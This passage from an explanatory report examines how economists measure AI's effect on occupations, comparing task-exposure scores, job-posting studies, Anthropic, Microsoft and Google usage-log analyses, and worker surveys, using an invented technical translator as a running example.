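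Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same effect after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries and found that postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Wages rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of the job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the more demanding parts, as with junior software engineers.

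In Singh's interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (2026), Klein Teeselink says the study compares jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, and he calls the evidence early. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the wage gain over two and a half years as slight. Lund and colleagues summarize the study more strongly, saying that only automation that lowers the expertise a job requires predicted wage stagnation and job loss.

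The part about job loss is hard to reconcile with Autor and Thompson, who found that employment grew in such occupations. Timing could explain the difference. An employer can stop advertising a job within weeks, while newly qualified people may take years to move into an occupation. Postings also reflect hiring plans, which can change before AI has replaced anyone. King's College London reports that postings fell more in countries with stricter employment protection, probably because firms there hesitate to hire people they may not need later. That finding is tentative because it rests on only 39 countries.

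Other research supports the general idea but doesn't settle how AI affects employment. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, combined German job vacancies with administrative records from 2017 to 2023. They found no displacement on average, but experts gained and non-experts often lost. In the model in Hosseini and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (2026), when AI makes an occupation easier to enter, wages depend on whether higher productivity outweighs the greater supply of workers.

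For translators, the prediction depends on which part of the job requires the most expertise. If it is producing fluent German, AI reduces the expertise the job requires, and more people can do what remains. If it is knowing whether a German engineer would misread an instruction, AI removes the easier work and leaves a job that requires more expertise. An exposure score is the same in either case because raters judge how much time AI saves, not how many people could do the rest.

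### Where adding up still works

Treating a job as the sum of its tasks is a fair approximation when someone uses or checks each task's result separately. If a client requires a translator to approve the glossary, the draft and the diagram labels one at a time, the translator can't reduce the number of checks by having AI do all three in sequence. The approximation also holds only if a mistake in one task leaves the others usable, and if the time AI frees doesn't change how well the worker does the remaining tasks.

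Chaining may also be too rare to matter much for now. Runs in Demirer and colleagues' data averaged 1.45 and 1.16 steps, so most AI use involved a single AI-assisted step on its own, or at most a short run. However, the usage data come from a 2025 release, and the researchers expect chains to lengthen as AI becomes more reliable.

The results also include good evidence for the simple score. In both sources and every version of the test, workflows with a larger share of exposed steps also had a larger share of steps done with AI. The O*NET data showed this relationship clearly but showed no clear effect of scattering. A rough ranking of occupations by likely AI use may lose little accuracy by ignoring the order of tasks.

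Summed scores can also predict average wages. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared US jobs at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure and found that higher exposure was associated with a 4.9% wage decline and no detectable change in employment. This average is compatible with all the models above, since it can combine occupations where pay rose with others where it fell by more than 4.9%.

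### What data exist on order and dependence

A researcher who wanted to do more than add up tasks would need data that O*NET lacks: the order of the steps, how long each takes by hand, how often AI succeeds, and how long checking and handing over take.

The PCF records order but covers only business processes, so it leaves out most of what a nurse or a teacher does. Event logs from companies' and public bodies' software are more precise because they record each step as it happens. Demirer and colleagues used eight such logs, including logs of traffic fines, loan applications and hospital treatment for sepsis, to check the sequences their language model produced. The model recovered much of the true order. Their conclusions from the O*NET sequences also held when they varied the prompt in ten ways. Generated sequences are therefore usable for broad comparisons, though a plausible order for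 an occupation isn't necessarily how any particular person works.

Data on how tasks depend on one another are even scarcer. Demirer and colleagues mention an index by Lee and Makridis that uses O*NET to estimate how much coordination each occupation requires. The index could help identify occupations where adding up tasks is risky, but it describes each occupation as a whole and can't show which tasks depend on which. Economy-wide figures can't show this either, since very different workflows can produce the same totals.

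The most direct method would be to observe the same work before and after people start using AI. For the translator, a useful record would show when each step began, which steps the system did unchecked, how many attempts it needed, and who received the result. It would also have to include errors found later, because otherwise a chain that saves time by letting mistakes through would look the same as one that works.

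## What usage logs measure and how they are fitted to the old categories

AI companies have a record of part of this work because people type their instructions into the companies' products. These usage logs show what people used AI for, which someone rating a task list can only estimate. The logs aren't sorted by occupation, so to connect them to jobs, researchers match each conversation to a category, nearly always one from O*NET.

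### One conversation, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early and influential study of this kind. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted a million conversations using Clio, an Anthropic tool in which Claude summarizes and classifies chats so that researchers see only totals.

Suppose a translator pastes a page of a pump manual into Claude and asks for an English translation. The translator then points out that the draft names the wrong valve, asks which terms are missing from the glossary, and asks for instructions to reuse on the next chapter.

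The conversation can enter the sample only if it took place between 16 and 23 December 2024 on a Free or Pro account. Handa and colleagues left out business customers, so the sample excludes the conversation if the translator used an agency's company account.

Next, a small Claude model filters out conversations that aren't relevant to any occupation. This one passes, but 23% of the conversations that passed were not for work. For example, a conversation in which someone planned their own diet counted towards the tasks of dietitians.

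Claude then finds the closest O*NET task. The full list is too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers arranged it as a tree with 12 broad categories, 474 narrower ones and 19,530 tasks. Claude picks a broad category, then a narrower one within it, then a single task. The translator's conversation is probably classified as translation, and the glossary and the reusable instructions aren't recorded.

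The researchers checked 150 classifications by hand and judged 95% acceptable at the top level, 91% at the middle level and 86% at the task level. That is a good result for such a long list of tasks, but a checker might well accept "translation" for a conversation that was mostly about writing instructions if O*NET has nothing closer.

To protect privacy, the researchers drop any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. They add up the rest by occupation. If a task belongs to several occupations, they split its count equally, so 300 conversations about a task that three occupations share become 100 for each, even if one employs far more people than the others.

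Finally, Claude sorts the conversation into one of five patterns, which the researchers group into automation and augmentation. The examples are invented:

| Pattern | Group | What a translator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Ask for a page in English and take the result |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Keep pasting in error messages from formatting software until they stop |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Ask for a draft, then for changes to it |
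| Validation | Augmentation | Write the translation and ask Claude to check it |
| Learning | Augmentation | Ask what a hydraulic term means |

Handa and colleagues classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Validation was the least common pattern, and nearly all of it involved translation.

These labels depend heavily on where the person does their share of the work. A translator who types corrections into the chat is iterating, which counts as augmentation. Another who copies the draft into a word processor and spends two hours correcting it there may do more by hand, but the chat contains only a single directive, which counts as automation. Handa and colleagues recognize this and suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than measured.

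### What the matching leaves out

If translators start doing something that O*NET doesn't list, the log will probably record it as more use of a listed task. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that about 49% of jobs had seen at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, almost the same as in its previous report. It also found few "novel" tasks, meaning existing O*NET tasks that had not appeared in the logs before. Translators could have taken on new kinds of work without changing this count.

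This problem comes from the matching, not the logs. Clio can also group conversations by topic without using O*NET. The March report used groups like these to identify growing uses, including drafting sales emails and monitoring financial markets. Researchers could compare the groups with the official task list to look for missing tasks, but people who know each occupation would have to judge which ones are new.

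Usage logs also lack the user's occupation. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 42% of the conversations that produced a translation were for work and 44% were personal; the rest were presumably mostly coursework. Even the work conversations must include many from people who aren't translators.

Many conversations contain more than one task. When Handa and colleagues allowed up to three tasks per conversation, they got similar totals, so a single label may be good enough for ranking tasks by how much people use AI for them. It is much less suitable for studying hybrid work, because it doesn't record the order of the steps or show that one person combined them.

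Agents can cause the opposite problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into smaller requests to the model, and according to the March report, the classifier labels these as distinct tasks. A programmer's single assignment might therefore count as several tasks, while a translator's long chat counts as one. Part of the apparent variety of AI use comes from how the software divides up its work.

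### How the companies' studies differ

Microsoft and Google have run similar studies with different designs. Google's study, by Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, appeared in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* in July 2026.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1 million Claude conversations, one week in December 2024 | 200,000 US Copilot conversations, January to September 2024 | 14.65 million Gemini interactions, two weeks in April 2026 |
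| Level of O*NET | Task statements, one per conversation | 332 intermediate work activities, several per conversation | Task statements, assigned to groups of similar conversations |
| Measure of success | None in the first study | User ratings, plus a model's estimates of completion and scope | None |
| Main result | 36% of occupations show use in at least a quarter of their tasks | People use AI most, and most successfully, for information work | Use appears in 68% of occupations, but in only 21% of tasks in the median occupation with any use |

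OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, by Aaron Chatterji and co-authors, also uses work activities, but not to measure how relevant AI is to each occupation, according to Microsoft's study, *Working with AI*. The OpenAI study's most important result here may be how little of ChatGPT's use is for work. Iscenko and colleagues cite a figure of about 69% for ChatGPT interactions outside work, and in Google's own consumer products the share was over 86%.

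Microsoft matches conversations to activities, a broader level of O*NET than tasks, which avoids some of the false precision of matching to single tasks. An activity such as explaining technical details belongs to many occupations, so the researchers don't have to guess which one the user is in. Like all of O*NET's broader levels, activities give less detail than tasks. The researchers also let a conversation match any number of activities, including none. On average they found about three for what the user wanted and six for what the AI did, and in 40% of conversations the two sets had nothing in common.

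The boundaries between activities are also vague. When two people labelled the same Copilot conversations, their agreement was about 0.51 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between people and the model was about 0.40.

Microsoft turns these labels into an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. The version for users' goals is:

score = Σ (weight × completion rate × scope share), counting only activities with at least 0.05% of use

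The weight is the activity's importance in the occupation, based on O*NET's ratings. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which a model thinks the AI finished what the user asked for. The scope share is the share in which the AI could help with at least a moderate part of the activity. For an invented translator:

| Activity | Weight | Share of use | Completion | Scope | Contribution |
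|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | 0.5 | 0.40% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Keeping up with the field | 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Conferring with engineers | 0.2 | 0.04% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The total is 0.39. If conferring with engineers rose from 0.04% of use to 0.05%, it would start to contribute 0.08, raising the score to 0.47. The researchers say that the scores depend strongly on this threshold and are better for comparing occupations than as absolute values. The ranking of occupations stayed much the same when they changed the threshold.

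The completion rate is an improvement on counting conversations, but it is hard to validate. When people and the model judged completion on another set of chats, their agreement was only 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another. Agreement between people was only 0.25, so the transcript may not show whether the task was completed. For example, a fluent translation that names the wrong valve looks complete until an engineer reads it. More reassuringly, activities with high completion rates also tended to get more thumbs up from users.

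Microsoft's scores rose over the nine months, mainly because people used Copilot for a wider range of activities. Another analysis of the same product found that individual users narrowed their range over time, so the researchers think the change probably came from new kinds of users rather than from AI spreading through each job. An occupation's score can therefore rise without anyone in it working differently.

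The companies' figures for automation are even harder to compare. In Google's data, fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive tasks, such as creative design, aimed at automation. Axios' *Google* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reported a higher level. But Google counts a conversation as automation only if the user wants the AI to do the core of the task, or a major part of it, from start to finish, and it has a separate category for substantial drafts that a person must edit heavily. If a translator asks for a page and then reworks it, the conversation could count as automation at Anthropic and as partial drafting at Google.

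### Observed exposure and its gap from theoretical exposure

In 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two Anthropic economists, used Claude's logs to measure observed exposure. They compared it with theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do.

How large the gap is depends on which theoretical measure one uses. The table compares the logs with the three versions of Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 scores, by counting the occupations that reach 50%:

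| Source | Occupations with at least half their tasks covered |
|---|---|
| 2023 ratings, no credit for extra software | 2.3% |
| 2023 ratings, half credit | 21.6% |
| 2023 ratings, full credit | 47.3% |
| Claude logs, December 2024 | 11% |
| Gemini logs, April 2026 | 11% |

Use is about 36 percentage points below the most generous exposure rating and about 11 points below the middle one, but already well above the strictest. Anthropic's June report describes theoretical exposure as an upper bound, but that can only be true of the two more generous ratings.

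The two kinds of exposure also measure different things. A task is theoretically exposed if AI could halve the time it takes. In Anthropic's first study, a task counted as used if 15 conversations from five accounts involved it, even if AI saved no time. Closing the gap between the two measures would not mean that AI had reached its potential. Part of the gap may also reflect work that people do with other companies' products.

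Handa and colleagues compared Claude logs with Eloundou and colleagues' prediction that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. The logs showed use at that level in about 57% of occupations. But the prediction is a share of workers and the log figure is a share of occupations, and the two can differ considerably. In Google's results, the 68% of occupations with observed use employ 88% of US workers.

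Observed exposure, as Iscenko and colleagues measured it, is the share of an occupation's tasks for which at least 25 people anywhere in the world had used Gemini. It is easy to misread as a description of a typical worker. Axios wrote that the average worker used AI for only 21% of tasks, and Iscenko and colleagues use similar wording. If translators have ten tasks and 250 translators each use Gemini for one of them, with 25 people on each task, observed exposure is 100%, even though each of the 250 uses AI for only a tenth of the tasks.

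Comparisons over time are also easy to misread. The share of jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks covered rose from 36% in Anthropic's first study to 49% when all its reports so far were combined. The combined figure can't fall, because a task that appeared once still counts even if nobody uses Claude for it any more.

### The measures Anthropic added in January 2026

Counting the tasks in a log treats a failed attempt the same as a finished one. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by having Claude answer questions about each transcript. The answers cover the skills of the user and the AI, how complex the task is, how much autonomy Claude has, whether it succeeds, and whether the task is for work, study or personal use.

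Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Appel and colleagues recalculated exposure by weighting each covered task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance to the job, which is more informative than simply counting tasks. Claude did well across much of the job in several occupations, including data entry keyers and database architects.

Claude rates its own work, based only on the conversation. The success rate for a task also varies with the user. In Anthropic's March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or 3 points higher when both groups did the same narrowly defined tasks. Experienced users may have learned to give better instructions, or people who got poor results may have left, which would make those who stayed look more skilled. If experience helps, two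 translators with identical task lists can have different exposure.

The January report also updated the split between automation and augmentation. Automation's share of conversations rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Appel and colleagues still see an underlying trend towards automation, but they suggest that new product features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged more collaboration in the autumn. Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when the product keeps changing.

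The researchers' most ambitious use of the logs was to explore possible deskilling. They removed the tasks they saw Claude doing from each job and looked at how much education the remaining tasks required. The tasks people bring to Claude tend to need more education than average, so removing them usually leaves work that requires less skill. Travel agents, for example, would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection. Property managers would be left with more skilled work, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations.

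Appel and colleagues state the main assumption, which is that tasks people do with AI will shrink as a part of the job. But by their own labels most conversations were augmentation, in which the person stays involved. The exercise also assumes that nothing new fills the gap. Suppose an invented translator has three equal tasks:

| | Years of education required |
|---|---|
| Translate manuals | 16 |
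| Resolve unclear passages with engineers | 16 |
| Complete clients' order forms | 13 |
| Average | 15 |
| Average without translating | 14.5 |
| Average if reviewing machine drafts (17 years) replaces translating | 15.3 |

Deleting the covered task makes the job look less skilled, but replacing that task with the checking that hybrid work requires makes the job look more skilled.

Handa and colleagues had used travel itineraries as an example of personal use that their method assigns to an occupation, and the June report lists itineraries among the most common personal plans. Much of the planning that the exercise takes away from travel agents may therefore be travellers organizing their own holidays. That could well hurt travel agents, but by leaving them with fewer customers rather than simpler work.

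### When a session is no longer a conversation

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully showed how people used its products, because agents were working through long tasks with little discussion. It added a classifier that labels what each conversation produces, using more than 30 categories such as documents, apps and translations. The classifier found an output in 93% of conversations in the chat product and Cowork, an Anthropic agent product. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), so the 93% includes many answers that most people wouldn't call finished work.

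Researchers can compare the same work across products by looking at its output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Under the older labels, the first would probably count as augmentation and the second as automation, even if the two articles were identical.

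Anthropic also had a classifier rate Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5, and Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the other two products. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they made the same kind of output. The gap was still 0.26 points when both groups used Sonnet models, so better models don't explain all of it. Translation was among the outputs with the least autonomy, because the source text largely determines the result.

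A single prompt is weak evidence of how much work the person did. A writer might spend an hour preparing the instructions and an afternoon checking the article, but the log would contain only one message from them. The classifier records the session's output but not what happened to it afterwards.

Evidence from Anthropic's own staff suggests how large this unrecorded part could be. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by monitoring the agents' work and building tools to follow it. A usage log may record the building of such a tool, probably as software development, but not the time someone spends reading. Anthropic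 is not a typical employer, but O*NET's lists were already missing these tasks.

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had not updated its Economic Index since 26 June, but it continued to study usage logs separately. On 5 November it released an analysis of 207,049 sessions from scientific research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. But Anthropic estimates that this work takes up only 27.6% of researchers' time. The share of sessions devoted to a task is therefore a poor measure of the time it takes.

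### How much the logs can support

The logs' great advantage is that they record behaviour. People don't have to remember what they did last month, and raters don't have to imagine what a model could do. Handa and colleagues found more scientific use than the 2023 ratings had led them to expect, and less in healthcare. Google found over ten thousand conversations about testing vehicle parts, rewiring and inspecting for wear, which it matched to car mechanics, an occupation whose tasks are 83% manual. A rater would probably have called most of that work unexposed. (Some of those mechanics may be car owners, as the classifier has to infer from the text whether a conversation is for work.)

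Logs also provide more current data than O*NET, which can go years without updating an occupation. Anthropic moved from one-week samples to daily sampling, and its data now show tax questions rising to eight times their normal level just before the US filing deadline.

The broad results are also fairly consistent. Microsoft's scores correlate at 0.73 with the 2023 ratings when weighted by employment, and all three companies find the most use in work with information. This is good evidence for a rough ranking of occupations but weaker evidence about particular tasks, where Iscenko and colleagues warn that their classifications are less certain.

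Each provider has logs only from its own users, and usage differs between providers. *Working with AI* notes that people use ChatGPT more for writing and Claude more for coding and mathematics. A study based on Claude alone will therefore tend to make programmers look more affected, and writers less, than one based on ChatGPT. Pooling the logs would help, but the companies would first have to agree on definitions, and they currently define automation differently.

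The usage data leave out some business use. Handa and colleagues excluded business use completely. Anthropic has since added data from the interface that lets companies build Claude into their own software, where automation is much more common. Google's study of 15 million interactions leaves out paid use of its equivalent interface, along with Workspace, its office software. It also leaves out Google Translate, which has more than a billion users, so the study may miss a good deal of machine translation.

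The companies also sell the products they are measuring. Microsoft's researchers disclose that they all worked there during the study. A company benefits if its product looks useful in every occupation and if it doesn't seem to replace anyone. Google's headline findings, that use is broad, shallow and mostly collaborative, fit both interests. The findings may still be right, and all three companies publish long lists of limitations, including most of the ones above. But such findings depend on judgement calls, like where to put the line between drafting and automating. The companies release totals but, for good reasons, keep the conversations private, so outsiders can't relabel a sample to see whether a different choice would change the results.

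Usage logs don't include people who don't use AI. If half of all translators don't use it, because they refuse to or their clients forbid it, the logs will look the same as if every translator used it half as often. Telling these cases apart requires asking translators, so researchers have begun to compare the logs with surveys.

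## Asking workers, and checking the logs against their answers

A survey can count the translators who never use AI, as long as it reaches a representative sample of workers and asks about their tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used such a survey in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* to calculate adoption rates for individual work activities, then compared the results with the companies' logs.

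### Ten activities per worker

Bick and colleagues added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that uses much of the wording of the government's monthly labour survey. About 5,000 people answered in each of four waves, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population on age, education, income, broad occupation and several other characteristics.

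Each worker types in a job title, which software matches to an occupation in the SOC. O*NET lists too many activities to ask about them all, so the worker sees only the ten most important detailed work activities for that occupation and ticks the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Workers who use AI on the job then tick the activities they regularly use it for. If 100 translators see an activity, 60 say they do it and 24 of those use AI for it, the activity's adoption rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Calculating this rate requires also counting the 36 who do the activity without AI.

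By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues describe this use as "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six were above 70%, including computer and information research scientists at 87.3%. The highest rate for any activity was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. An occupation can have a higher rate than any of its activities because a worker who uses AI for just one activity counts as a user.

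These results fit poorly with exposure scores, which give everyone who does a task the same rating. The activity alone explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a particular worker used AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44%, while adding only the worker's age, sex, race and education instead raised it to 13%.

Experience may be part of the reason. Among AI users, those who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more activities than newer users in the same occupation. The early users may simply have been keener, but people whose other activities commonly involve AI were also more likely to use it for any given activity. That fits the idea that people learn to use AI on one part of the job and then try it on the rest. However, the result relies on comparing workers within broad occupational groups, and was too imprecise to interpret when the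 researchers compared people in the same detailed occupation.

### Where exposure scores go wrong

Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across activities. (The range for occupations leaves out a 2018 measure of exposure to machine learning, which explained less than 1%.)

| Exposure score | Variation explained across occupations | Variation explained across activities |
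|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 5% | 7% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 40% | 34% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 50% | 44% |
| Webb | 23% | Not available |
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | Not available |

The most generous of the 2023 scores predicted adoption far better than the strictest one. Felten's index did slightly better still, although it is based on the abilities an occupation requires rather than on ratings of its tasks. So a detailed task list may add little when the aim is only to rank occupations by adoption. The better scores probably all benefit from separating desk work from physical work, which is an easy distinction to make.

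To find the largest errors, the researchers used ζ to predict each occupation's adoption rate:

| Occupation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |

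Clerical workers used AI much less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules and standardized procedures limit their use, and that they may have less technical skill or less to gain. They think adoption was higher than predicted where workers have more autonomy. That is plausible for chief executives and teachers, but less so for laundry workers.

Some of the gaps may be due to chance. An occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included, and with 20 people the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 11 percentage points. The biggest gaps will therefore tend to come from occupations with unusual samples. The clerical pattern is more convincing because it appears in several similar occupations.

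### Why the survey and the logs disagree

Bick and colleagues use a simple equation to show what a log counts:

chats about a task = task's share of all work × adoption rate × chats needed each time

Suppose writing reports makes up 20% of all work and translating makes up 2%. Workers use AI for 30% of the reports, with one chat each, and for 60% of the translations, with five chats each. Reports contribute 0.20 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.06, and translations contribute 0.02 × 0.60 × 5 = 0.06. The two tasks have equal shares of the log, even though the adoption rate is twice as high for translating and AI helps with five times as much report-writing as translating.

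To compare their survey with three companies' logs, the researchers converted each source into shares of AI use across O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities. The table shows two correlations for each pair of sources, one based on the shares themselves and one based only on how the activities rank.

| Sources compared | Correlation of shares | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 |
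| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 |

All the ordinary correlations are below 0.4, including those between different companies' logs. The rank correlations are noticeably higher, so the sources agree moderately well about which activities involve more AI use. They disagree most about a few very large activities. The top ten activities account for 46% of use in the Claude data, 53% in ChatGPT and 61% in Copilot, but only 22% in the survey. In each comparison between the survey and a log, a single activity accounts for more than half of the total squared difference.

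The largest activity on ChatGPT is "Edit written materials or documents". OpenAI's classifier assigns over 15% of messages to it, but only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations that O*NET links to it. In the survey, the activity accounts for 0.1% of AI use.

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit documents. O*NET usually describes an activity together with its purpose, so a lawyer's editing counts as part of drafting legal documents and a scientist's as part of writing up research. The text of a chat shows a classifier the activity, but usually not the user's occupation and often not the purpose. If a translator pastes in a paragraph of English and asks for smoother wording, the classifier would label this as editing English, although in O*NET it would be part of translating.

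The error gets worse when researchers add up tasks by occupation, because the translator's chat then counts as evidence that editors use AI. Bick and colleagues give a similar example of an economics professor who asks AI to analyse data for a study. O*NET would class this as researching a topic in the professor's field, but a classifier may choose a data analysis activity that isn't on the list for economics professors. Bick and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI use by occupation are likely to be inaccurate if they come from logs classified this way.

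The survey also gives an incomplete picture of AI use. Its largest activity, "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", accounts for 4.1% of AI use, compared with 0.2% or less in every log. People doing this work presumably ask a chatbot for an agenda or a summary of a report, rather than asking it to direct operations. The survey connects AI use to a job but doesn't record the individual steps, which the logs show without identifying the job. Bick and colleagues suggest classifying chats by basic activities instead of O*NET's more specific ones. When earlier waves of their survey asked about basic activities, writing ranked first, as it did in OpenAI's data.

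Misfiling between similar activities doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Grouping the 332 activities into 37 broader ones raises the survey's correlation with both ChatGPT and Claude to 0.54, but its correlation with Copilot reaches only 0.21. The Claude data also come from a March 2025 release, before the survey asked about tasks, and each company has different users.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, propose correcting for the difference in users by reweighting logs to match the workforce. They report that computer and mathematical occupations generate 32% of consumer Claude conversations but account for 3.4% of US employment. However, the 32% is based on the tasks that Anthropic's classifier assigned to the conversations. If the classifier labels a translator's chat as editing, the reweighting will adjust the wrong occupation. Checking for such errors requires asking users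 what their occupations are.

### Managers who rarely ask about management

In April 2026, Anthropic began inviting a new random sample of Claude users each month to take a survey, all with personal accounts at least two weeks old (Anthropic, 2026). For its June report, it linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions, leaving out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

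About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, similar to those occupations' share of Claude use. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Since managers are 7% of US workers, they appear underrepresented among Claude users in the logs but overrepresented in the survey. Reweighting the logs to match the workforce would therefore increase the weight on management when it should probably reduce it.

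Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for tasks other than management, and notes that many respondents named judgement and management as things AI can't do. These other tasks could be a sign of roles merging, for example if a manager now makes the charts that an analyst used to make. But they could also be ordinary side tasks, since managers already wrote emails and fixed spreadsheets before chatbots. Some sessions may even be management that a classifier labels only as writing, such as when a manager asks for help wording a performance review.

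A rough calculation suggests that managers aren't unusual. If they had as many sessions each as other respondents, and nobody else asked about management, 4/23 or about 17% of their sessions would be about management. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) reports a similar figure for workers in eight occupational groups, which include marketing, finance and law but not management. The study, done for OpenAI, linked over 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages to the senders' stated jobs.

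| Type of task in the message | Share |
|---|---|
| Generic, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings | 61.5% |
| Associated with the user's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Associated with another occupation | 16.8% |

Nearly four-fifths of the messages that didn't match the user's occupation were therefore generic. Chin and Richmond partly avoided the editing problem by manually labelling editing as generic. If managers are like these workers, most of the gap between 23% and 4% is unrelated to merging roles.

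Even the last row of the table includes work that people probably did before AI. Troubleshooting software was among the three most common engineering tasks in every group outside engineering, and calculating financial data was similarly common outside finance. Chin and Richmond found that, among people who sent a typical number of messages, those in the smallest workspaces sent 18.9% of their messages about other occupations' tasks, compared with 16.3% for those in the largest. AI may be helping people in small workspaces do without specialists, but people in small firms have always had to cover several jobs. As Chin and Richmond acknowledge, the messages can't show how the same people would have divided their work without AI.

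People's accounts of their own jobs provide better evidence of merging. In Anthropic's linked survey, 82% of respondents said AI had expanded the scope of their work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that people in the highest- and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains, most often because they were doing new tasks. Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, published in November 2026 as *Working with AI* (also the title of Microsoft's Copilot study), found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. All of these people and companies already used Claude, so their answers show that some roles are changing but not how common this is. Asking managers whose job each task used to be would distinguish merged roles from side tasks that workers already did.

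### Why people report more exposure than the logs show

Anthropic also asked respondents how large a share of their tasks AI could already do without any help. They chose from five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic used the midpoint of each band to calculate reported exposure. Reported exposure was higher in occupations with higher observed exposure, which suggests the answers contain information. But it consistently exceeded observed exposure.

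The two measures would differ even if everyone answered perfectly, because reported exposure is about what AI could do, while observed exposure requires people to have used it. Anthropic explains that in its version of observed exposure, a task counts only if there is enough work-related use of Claude for it. A task that people do together with Claude gets half the weight of one they automate.

Suppose translators have ten tasks that take equal time, and Claude's logs show enough use for four of them to count. Two are fully automated and two are augmented, so observed exposure is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 30%. One translator does only five of the ten tasks, including all four that involve Claude. If AI can do only the two automated tasks on its own, this translator should report 2/5, or 40%. A translator with the same job but more confidence in AI might think it could do all four and report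 80%.

Anthropic's two explanations for the gap are that people don't do every task in their occupation and that the survey reaches heavier users of AI. Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. The more experienced workers may know more about the difficult parts of the job, or do more of them.

A share is also hard to interpret when AI changes the job itself. A translator who has handed all the drafting to AI might stop thinking of it as part of the job. The remaining work is mostly checking and talking to clients, which AI can't do alone, so the translator could choose a lower band than before, even though AI now does more of the original work.

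### How much involvement workers expect

Between January and May 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford collected ratings from 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts on 844 O*NET tasks in 104 occupations. People can do all of these tasks on a computer. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short audio interview, then rated only tasks they were familiar with.

In one question, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason workers gave for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

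To measure the division of work between people and AI, *Future of Work with AI Agents* introduced the Human Agency Scale:

| Level | Role of the person |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because AI does the task alone |
| H2 | Gives minimal input, which improves the result |
| H3 | Works as an equal partner, and the two do better together than either alone |
| H4 | Gives input that AI needs to complete the task |
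| H5 | Stays involved continuously, because AI can't function otherwise |

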